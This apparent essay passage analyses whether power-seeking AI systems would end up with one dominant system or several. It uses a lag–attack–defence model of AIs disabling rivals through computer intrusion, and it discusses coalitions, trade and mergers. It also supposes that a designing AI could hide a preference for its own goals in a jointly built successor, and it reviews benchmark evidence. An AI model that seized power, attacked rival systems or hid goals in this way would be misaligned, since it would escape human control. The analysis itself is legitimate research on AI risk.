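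His argument therefore supports the view that a system could dominate with much less than full coverage, but not that a very narrow one could. Among narrow systems, the best candidate is still the computer-intrusion specialist, because all its rivals run on computers.

### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this kind of contest in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They wanted to know how likely a unipolar outcome is once at least one power-seeking AGI exists. In their lag–attack–defence model, the leading system tries to disable a second system permanently before the second can protect itself. The model has four lengths of time:

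- **Takeoff time (T)** runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals freely and can plan an attack or a defence.
- **Lag (L)** is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the second system's.
- **Attack time (A)** is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (D)** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

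If the clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins, its attack comes at T + A and the second system's defence is ready at L + T + D. The leader wins if

T + A < L + T + D, or more simply A < L + D.

Takeoff time cancels out because it appears on both sides, so takeoff could last a day or ten years without changing the result, provided that it takes the same time for both systems. The lag always helps the leader. With no lag, the second system survives if it can defend itself faster than the leader can attack. With a lag of 15 days, its defence has to be more than 15 days faster than the attack.

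In the model, the leader is certain to win if an attack takes less time than the lag, because its target will still be in takeoff when the attack comes. It is also certain to win if an attack takes less time than a defence, even if both systems start together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose odds for an imagined person who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. Those odds gave a probability of at least 92 per cent that there would be a single winner. In another of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, and the probability is only about 0.3 per cent. Without good estimates of these times, the model can support almost any forecast.

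Research on cybersecurity gives a rough idea of whether one system could dominate the others. According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, it suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it as investment rises. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. There is only a 1 per cent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender fixes 99 flaws and the attacker finds five of the 100, the attack fails 95 per cent of the time.

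But a fix protects a machine only once it has reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack it. The model produced working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The time needed for defence therefore includes delivering a fix as well as finding one.

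The simple model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the second system can only defend or pursue other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Each knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two systems.
5. An attack succeeds if and only if the target has not completed its defence.
6. There is only one round.
7. Neither knows what the other has decided when it makes its own choice.
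8. They can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relaxed the first four assumptions in more complicated versions of the model and discussed the others more briefly.

They also assumed that the systems are general, plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. The model does not cover a program that designs proteins on request and then stops. It also does not cover a system that aims to attack but is very bad at breaking into computers, unless the model allows extra time for that system to learn.

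### Adding specialists to the model

The table gives an invented example in days. Acquiring a missing skill takes 30 days, whether the skill is for attack or defence.

| Who lacks a relevant skill? | Attack | Lag | Defence | Lag + defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system | 30 | 15 | 20 | 35 | The leader wins |
| Only the attacker | 60 | 15 | 20 | 35 | Both survive |
| Both systems | 60 | 15 | 50 | 65 | The leader wins |
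| Only the defender | 30 | 15 | 50 | 65 | The leader wins easily |

Specialisation saves the second system when only the attacker has something to learn. When both do, the delays cancel, just as takeoff time did. If a is the extra time the attacker needs and d the extra time the defender needs, the leader wins when

a − d < L + D − A.

The right-hand side is five days in this example, so specialisation protects the second system only if the delay it causes the attacker exceeds the delay it causes the defender by more than five days.

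The bottom row of the table could describe an intrusion specialist attacking a drug-design specialist. The attack succeeds with 35 days to spare, compared with five days when neither system lacks a skill. A world of specialists could therefore be less stable than a world of equally matched general systems if the leading specialist works in a field that is useful for attack. If the drug designer were in the lead, it would have to learn to break into computers before it could threaten a rival already skilled at keeping intruders out.

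The defender might buy protection instead of developing it. If a security company could install a good defence in five extra days instead of 30, the defence time in the third row would fall from 50 days to 25. The attack would still take 60 days, and both systems would survive. Buying an attack is probably harder, since few reputable firms sell one. But a company that protects every other specialist knows all their weaknesses, so it would be unusually well placed to take control of them.

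Specialisation has a different effect if it slows work by a percentage instead of adding a fixed number of days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein showed this with a shortage of resources that slows attack and defence but leaves the lag unchanged. In their example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The lag and defence add up to 101, so the leader just wins. If attack and defence both take 50 per cent longer, the slowdown adds 50 units to the attack but only 25 to the defence. The attack then takes 150 while the lag and defence add up to 126, so the second system survives. If a defence took longer than an attack, the same slowdown would widen the leader's margin.

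### Several rivals and coalitions

To dominate the others, a system has to beat every one of them. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of beating them all is about 59 per cent. If all five share a weakness, one method may work against them all, which would keep the chance close to 90 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect varied systems to be harder to conquer.

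Systems that specialise in different subjects may still run on similar software. If their developers built them from one base model, an attack that works on one could work on the rest. Three general models from unrelated companies might therefore be harder to dominate than ten specialists built from the same base model.

Having more rivals also makes attacking more dangerous. In the versions of the model where each system chooses between attack and defence, one that chooses attack has no defence if another system attacks first. A system therefore has good reason to defend itself when it isn't sure it is ahead, and it is harder to be sure with more rivals.

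Rivals can also join forces, as European states did against Louis XIV and Napoleon, when France was stronger than any one of its neighbours. Suppose the leading AI system has a strength of 5 and three others have strengths of 3, 3 and 2. The leader can beat any of them alone, but their combined strength is 8. If all four grow at the same rate, the coalition can hold the leader back indefinitely.

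A coalition has less time to act if the leader grows faster. If the leader doubles its strength every six months and the others double theirs every 12, the leader overtakes all three combined after about eight months. The three would have to notice the danger, agree on a response and act before then. Diminishing returns would help them by slowing the leader's growth, which would give them time to catch up.

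Human empires stop growing partly because their own officials and generals become hard to coordinate. A leading AI system might avoid much of this problem if its parts are copies with the same goals, so we may overestimate the limits on its size if we judge by empires. But AI systems could also negotiate with each other much faster than seventeenth-century ambassadors could, which would help a coalition form in time to stop the leader. The case for several lasting powers is therefore strongest when many systems, whether or not they are specialists, reach similar strength at about the same time and keep growing at similar rates.

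### Does the leader need its rivals?

A system that could win a conflict might still be better off without one. In the later versions of the model, a system attacks if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N,

where p is its chance of winning, V the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect V to be much greater than N, and N to be somewhat greater than F. If V is 100, N is 60 and F is 50, the system attacks whenever its chance of winning exceeds 20 per cent.

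Trade can change this calculation. If the victim and its allies would stop trading with an attacker that failed, F might fall from 50 to 0, and the system would need a better than 60 per cent chance of winning. If victory also destroyed a rival whose chips the attacker needs, V might fall from 100 to 70, and the required chance would rise to about 86 per cent.

The best reason to think that specialisation discourages conquest is that specialised systems depend on each other. A system that designs drugs and one that designs chips can both gain from trade, whereas copies of one general system have little to sell each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect more trade, and so fewer attacks, when systems differ.

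Dependence protects some specialists more than others. Every AI system needs chips, so a specialist that makes them would have many customers with a reason to defend it, while few systems need a tax adviser to survive. Dependence can also shrink over time, because a leading system can stockpile what it buys or learn to make it. Even suppliers and customers that need each other may fight, as Britain and Germany did in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

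An attacker may also be able to take over a supplier without destroying it. If it could seize a chip factory and keep the machines running, victory would be worth 100 again, and the factory's usefulness would make it a better target. The supplier could deter this by arranging to erase its model if anyone attacked, so that the attacker would win a factory it didn't know how to run. That threat works only if the attacker believes it and has no copy of the model.

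If the specialists are tools with no goals of their own, the same calculation applies to their owners. A government might value victory very highly for reasons unrelated to trade, such as fear that a hostile government will attack first.

### How close are the rivals today?

The length of the lag matters in every version of the model. The developers of general AI models are currently close in capability. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in 2023, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times. The median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

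Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are somewhat further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. In October 2025, it estimated the gap at about three months. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

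The gap depends on the domain. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which matter most for attack and defence. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and suggests, from imperfect data, that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If so, the four-month average could be closer to eight months.

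A gap measured in months can also fail to show how far ahead the leader is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, with both scoring 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. By then, the best closed model scored 60.

These gaps are short for companies competing for customers, but they could be very long in a conflict. The attack in the example above took 30 days, so a leader four months ahead would win however quickly its rival could defend itself. A leader that planned to gain power by winning elections or buying most of the world's computing power would probably need years, and its rivals could catch up in that time. A leader that could break into its rivals' computers and sabotage their training might need only days or weeks.

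Published scores are an imperfect guide to how long rivals take to catch up with the leading model. A model stays at the top until a better one appears, but a rival may have matched it before then. Some new leaders may also come from the company that already led. Companies can use models internally before releasing them, so the best system may not be on any public ranking.

The figures describe general models, so the short gaps are some evidence against one system dominating, but no evidence that specialists could coexist. Similar rankings for specialised systems in medicine, chip design or cyber-defence would be more relevant, but most of those fields don't have them.

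### Why the gap may grow

A lead that stays the same in months can become a much larger gap in ability. If ability doubles every 12 months, a developer with a four-month lead has a system about 1.26 times as capable as its rival's. If AI research automation shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make the developer's system 16 times as capable.

Bostrom gave a similar example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote. Two projects each need a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. The first nine months take each project to the "crossover point", after which its system's improvement comes mainly from the system itself. Progress is then much faster, so the last stage takes only three months. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, but its rival doesn't reach the crossover point until month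 15. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

The simple lag–attack–defence model implies that this acceleration makes no difference, because it changes neither the lag, the attack time nor the defence time. That follows from the assumption that a completed defence always works, however capable the attacker is. It seems unlikely that a defence designed by one system would stop another that is 16 times as capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest an alternative in which the chance of success depends on the two sides' resources. For example, if the leader spends C₁ units of computing power on the conflict and its rival spends C₂, the leader's chance of winning might be

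C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m).

The exponent m sets how much an advantage in resources matters. A leader that spends four times as much as its rival wins 80 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 94 per cent of the time when m is 2. In such a model, the shape of the takeoff does matter, because it affects how many resources each side has when the conflict begins.

The gap could also grow if a leading company kept its best model for its own research, because rivals could no longer learn from its answers and might not know how far behind they were. More developers would narrow the gap, because each new one is likely to fall somewhere between the leader and the next best. Specialisation could therefore lengthen the lead in domains with few developers. If only two companies work on cyber-defence, one may be years ahead of the other, even while a dozen companies' general models are only weeks apart.

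### Merging by agreement

A world of many systems could also become a singleton without a fight, because the systems or their owners might agree to merge rather than waste resources on war. Suppose two equally strong systems are competing for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 40. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each can expect 30 from fighting. If they merged and served both sets of goals equally, each would get the equivalent of 50.

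The systems could also agree to divide the resources and stay separate, but an agreement may not last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, explain that rational rivals may fight if they have reason to lie about their strength or can't trust each other to keep a promise. They think both problems would affect AI systems. If the weaker system gives up some of its computing power to avoid a fight, the stronger one becomes stronger still and has even more reason to attack later.

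Merging would prevent AI systems from breaking promises to each other. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* points out that a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, disappears if the players become one agent. Two AI systems might merge by designing a successor together, checking that it would honour the agreed terms, and handing over their resources to it. In an Emerj poll of 32 AI researchers, about 58 per cent of respondents expected AI to stay fragmented. AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024) dates the poll to 2019, and Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* warns that the participants might be unrepresentative.

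Checking the successor could be the hardest step. The more capable designer might hide in it a preference for its own goals, which the other might be unable to find. A specialist in law or medicine would struggle to inspect an AI system designed by a specialist in AI research. More parties also make agreement harder. Six systems form 15 pairs, any of which could disagree, and each system has an incentive to hold out for better terms once the other five have agreed. Governments could also block a merger, especially if it would put a rival country's military systems and their own under joint control.

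If the specialists all handed over their skills to a common successor, it could be superhuman in virtually every domain, which would make it one general system. If they stayed separate but gave a joint authority the power to overrule any of them, they would together form a singleton. That singleton would be general only if their combined skills covered virtually every domain.

Specialists that depend on each other have less reason to attack each other but more reason to merge. In the earlier vaccine example, six firms needed four weeks longer than a single owner because they had to negotiate every exchange of data. The more often specialists trade, the more time they could save by merging.

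## What evidence would tell lasting specialisation from a passing stage?

Today's AI systems are all better at some things than others, but this can't show whether specialisation will last, because both sides of the argument expect it. The unevenness could be permanent, or it could be a stage on the way to a general system, with gaps that developers haven't filled yet.

The useful evidence is how test scores have changed, because today's scores alone don't show whether a specialised system's lead is shrinking. For example, a specialised medical system might now beat the best general system by 20 points on a test of diagnosis. If the gap was also about 20 points in each of the past two years, nothing suggests that it is closing. If it was 60 points two years ago and 35 last year, the general system may well catch up soon.

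### What to look for

The table lists six things to track and what we should expect to see in each case.

| Observation | If specialisation lasts | If it is a passing stage |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist margin over time | It holds steady or grows in most broad domains | It shrinks in one domain after another |
| Share of score variation explained by one factor, among systems of similar age | It falls as systems grow apart | It stays high or rises |
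| Transfer between distant domains | Training in one rarely helps in the other, and may harm it | Training in one increasingly helps in the other |
| Entry time | It stays long except between closely related domains | It falls in most domains, including those with slow feedback |
| What developers of specialists do | They keep training their own models | They switch to adapting general models |
| Trade between systems | Systems buy services they can't perform themselves | Systems buy only to save money, and replace suppliers when it pays |

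None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. A specialist can keep its margin even after a general system appears, so a lasting margin supports specialisation less strongly than a vanishing margin counts against it. The factor analysis would have to include specialised systems, which existing studies mostly leave out.

Robot control offers some recent evidence about margins and transfer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6 per cent. Anthropic says the new model beat most systems designed specifically to control robots, and improved even at tasks it had never explicitly trained for. That looks like transfer to a distant domain, though outsiders can't check what was in the training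 data. Some specialised robot-control systems are apparently still ahead.

A specialist margin can also mislead if the specialist is a general model underneath. OpenAI says that Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers, scored higher than the standard version on a set of legal assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. But OpenAI could presumably configure the same model for accountants too. The share of new specialist products that start from general models, and whether that share is rising, would be more informative.

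Trade between systems is just as easy to misread. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Muse Ember, a model Meta sells for $0.10 per million input tokens to do repetitive work while a larger model plans. The larger model could probably do the repetitive work itself at a higher price. Testers could check this by cutting a system off from its suppliers and seeing whether it can still finish the job. If it can, the trade isn't evidence of lasting specialisation.

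### One general system or several?

All six observations are about how general the systems are, so they can't show how many general systems there will be. The margins and entry times might look exactly the same whether one company owned a general system or three did. To tell these cases apart, we would have to watch the owners:

- How long does the second developer take to match the first, and is that delay growing?
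- Can customers who lose access to one system get the same work from another?
- Is the leader's share of the world's computing power rising?
- Can any owner stop the others from training or releasing their systems?

Benchmark scores from November 2026 are more consistent with several general systems than with one, because the ranking changed between programming and business tasks but each company's model was competitive in both. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 led the programming benchmark with 69.9 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 65.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 61.2. Carbon led the business benchmark with 53.9 per cent, followed by Fable with 51.4 and Astra with 41.4.

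Rankings alone wouldn't show whether a company had secretly pulled ahead or had gained legal or military power over its rivals. The last two questions therefore matter most, although they are the hardest to answer.

### Measuring how fast systems learn

How quickly a specialist can enter a new field is the most direct evidence of whether it will remain a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues also consider speed of adaptation the right measure of progress. The closest thing to a public measure of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills.

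The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to work out by experiment what each action does, guess what counts as winning and then win a series of harder levels. Book learning is little help because the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and quick reflexes don't help because nothing moves between turns.

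*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the designers tried to make every game new. They judged two games to be probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games as examples and kept 110 private, with mechanics that mostly differ from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it only if at least two finished it.

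The score for each level is based on

(h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI needed. If a person took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25 per cent. If it took 100, it gets 1 per cent. Exploratory moves count too, so a system that tries everything at random scores badly even if it eventually wins. Later levels have more weight, and the bonus for beating people is small.

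The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. It was first reported as 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, before the foundation adjusted its scoring. Scores then rose very quickly.

| System | When reported | Standard harness | With the provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored in April | 0.50% | – |
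| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures are a little less certain than the others because they come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report on results the foundation published that month. Even without them, the best score on the standard harness rose from half a per cent to over 60 per cent in about six months.

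ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

Purpose-built systems led at first and then fell behind. The best AI in a July 2025 preview of the games was StochasticGoose, a small network that learned by trial and error. It scored 12.58 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). General models still scored below 1 per cent when the games launched eight months later. Faisal reports that in December 2026 the winner of a contest for specially prepared systems scored 72.56 per cent, less than Fable 5.2 scored on the standard harness. The comparison is rough because the contest systems have to run offline and the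 games were not the same each time. In this one small domain, though, the specialists lost their lead, as we would expect if specialisation were a passing stage.

### What the harness gap means

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model retains. In the standard harness, a model loses its hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves that reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets long. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

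Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper.

Whether the higher score should count depends on the kind of help the model had. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An experiment with a hand-built harness supports this distinction. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The engineers had supplied a skill that didn't transfer. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, worked on almost all of the private games.

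The higher score is more relevant to coexistence, because customers and rivals care about results, and because human players can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. Anyone who claims that a system is general should therefore say which harness it used.

Comparisons over time also need to use the same harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 per cent, about eight times Sol's instead of nearly thirteen.

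Perfect scores on short games don't show that a system could keep track of lessons for months or years, as entering a profession may require. The games take people about 20 minutes at most, and Astra still did much worse when it had to decide for itself what to write down.

### From games to professions

Some of the improvement may come from practice at this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well with common mechanics but scored below the older model when a game combined its rules in less familiar ways. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

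The foundation suspects the same thing happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once correctly matched the numbers in a grid to the colours ARC uses for them, although nobody had told it which colours those were or named the test. A model can therefore be excellent at learning new games of a known type but less good at learning something of a new type.

The games also measure only one part of entry time. If a system has to carry out n experiments one after another, each takes time t, and approval or construction adds a further delay w, then

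entry time = n × t + w.

ARC-AGI-3 measures something like n, the number of tests a system needs to master a domain. A system that needs 10,000 one-minute tests to master a kind of software will take about a week. One that needs six 18-month clinical trials to master an area of medicine will take nine years. Halving n would save three and a half days in the first case and four and a half years in the second, but medicine would still take hundreds of times as long. A high score is therefore much better evidence that a system can quickly master digital domains than that it can quickly master slow physical ones.

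The score also omits cost, so a system that needs few actions to learn a game may still be expensive to run at current prices. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly treats the ARC tests as diagnostic tools rather than a definition of reasoning.

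A better test would measure entry time in real professions, from when a developer begins work on a domain to when its system first beats the experts. The measurement has to include unfinished attempts. If a developer starts on ten domains, masters four in an average of six months, and still hasn't mastered the other six after two years, its median entry time is more than two years, though it may advertise six months by counting only the four it mastered.

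### How much should one observation count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to update a belief when new evidence arrives. Let L be the view that specialisation will last, S the view that it is a passing stage, and E an observation. If L and S are the only possibilities,

P(L given E) = P(E given L) × P(L) / [P(E given L) × P(L) + P(E given S) × P(S)].

Suppose E is that a general system overtakes the best specialist in drug design within two years. We might give this a probability of 0.2 if specialisation lasts and 0.7 if it is a passing stage. Starting from even odds, the probability of L after seeing E is

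0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.45, or about 22 per cent.

Suppose lasting specialisation and a passing stage are equally likely at first, and the probability that no general system overtakes the specialist within two years is 0.8 if specialisation lasts and 0.3 if it is a passing stage. If two years pass and no general system has overtaken the specialist, the probability of lasting specialisation rises from 50 to about 73 per cent.

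By the same rule, measuring ability at a single point in time is nearly useless for telling whether specialisation will last. Uneven ability today might have a probability of 0.95 if specialisation lasts and 0.90 if it doesn't, so observing it would raise L from 50 to only 51 per cent.

A second observation as strong as the first would cut the probability of L from 22 to about 8 per cent, but only if the two were independent, which they often won't be. If one new model overtakes the specialists in both drug design and chip design, the second success is less surprising once we know about the first. The probability of that second success might then be 0.6 if L is true and 0.8 if it is false, and the probability of L would fall only to about 18 per cent.

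People will disagree about the inputs. Someone who thinks specialisation could easily survive the loss of drug design might replace 0.2 with 0.4, which leaves L at 36 per cent. Writing such numbers down before the result is known is useful because almost anyone can persuade themselves afterwards that they expected it.

### Obstacles to measurement

A test stops being useful when systems get close to full marks. If a specialist's accuracy rises from 98 to 99.9 per cent while a general system's rises from 80 to 98, the general system goes from making ten times as many errors as the specialist to making twenty times as many. Yet the gap in scores shrinks from 18 points to 1.9, which looks like rapid convergence. Reporting error rates as well as scores would show that the specialist's relative lead had grown.

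Replacing a saturated test interrupts the trend. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A low first score wouldn't mean that AI had become worse at learning. Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, the method behind Epoch AI's index, but stitching works only if enough systems take both the old test and the new one.

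Public tests may never cover some of the most important systems. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A public ranking that left it out would understate how far ahead a cyber specialist could be. A company might also hold back a general model, which would make specialisation look more durable in the ranking than it is.

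Many domains have no good test. If a system passes tests in 12 domains and another 28 have none, it may be superhuman in anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent of the 40 domains. The middle of that range isn't a safe guess, because AI systems tend to be best in the domains that are easiest to test.

Choosing domains after the results are in can make almost any view look right. Suppose a specialist has a 70 per cent chance of still leading its domain in two years if specialisation lasts, and a 20 per cent chance if it is a passing stage. If we name one domain in advance and its specialist is still ahead, L, the probability that specialisation lasts, rises from 50 to 78 per cent. But if we look at ten domains and report only that at least one specialist is still ahead, L rises to just 53 per cent, assuming the domains are independent, because there is an 89 per cent chance of that result even in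 a passing stage.

### A test fixed in advance

An independent body could avoid much of this by publishing the rules before it tests anything. One version might work like this:

1. **Domains.** The body lists 20 broad domains, including slow and physical ones such as running clinical trials and managing factories. It keeps five more secret.
2. **Threshold.** In each domain, a system and a team of leading human experts attempt the same 200 tasks. The system passes if it does better on at least 150 of them.
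3. **Generality.** A system counts as general if it passes in at least 18 of the 20 listed domains.
4. **Period.** The body repeats the test every six months for five years.
5. **Access.** Developers must submit their best models, including unreleased ones. The results state the harness, the tools, the cost and the owner.

With 200 tasks, luck would rarely decide the result. A system whose true win rate against the experts was 65 per cent would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of winning 150 or more. In slow fields the body might have to use fewer, larger tasks and accept less precision. Where possible, it should score work by outcomes, such as whether patients recover, because judges may not recognise work that is better than their own.

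Each year the body would reveal one of the five secret domains and measure each system's entry time, which is how long it took to pass. Developers couldn't prepare for these domains specifically, so a system that did well only on the published list would be easy to identify.

If one owner's system counted as general by the end, the world would be in the *one general system* case. If two or more owners had general systems, it would be in the *several general systems* case, unless one of them could overrule the rest. If no system passed in 18 domains, but three or more owners each led in several domains where their systems passed, and none controlled the others, the *specialists only* case would have held for those five years. If hardly any system passed outside software and mathematics, the test would have ended too early to decide.

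Eighteen out of 20 is an arbitrary threshold, so the body should also publish what would change at 16 or 20. Two practical problems are more serious. Companies may refuse to submit their best models unless a government makes them, and five years may be too short. The chance that no system would count as general within that time might be 40 per cent if specialisation is a passing stage and 90 per cent if it lasts. Five years without a general system would then raise a 50 per cent probability of lasting specialisation to only about 69 per cent.
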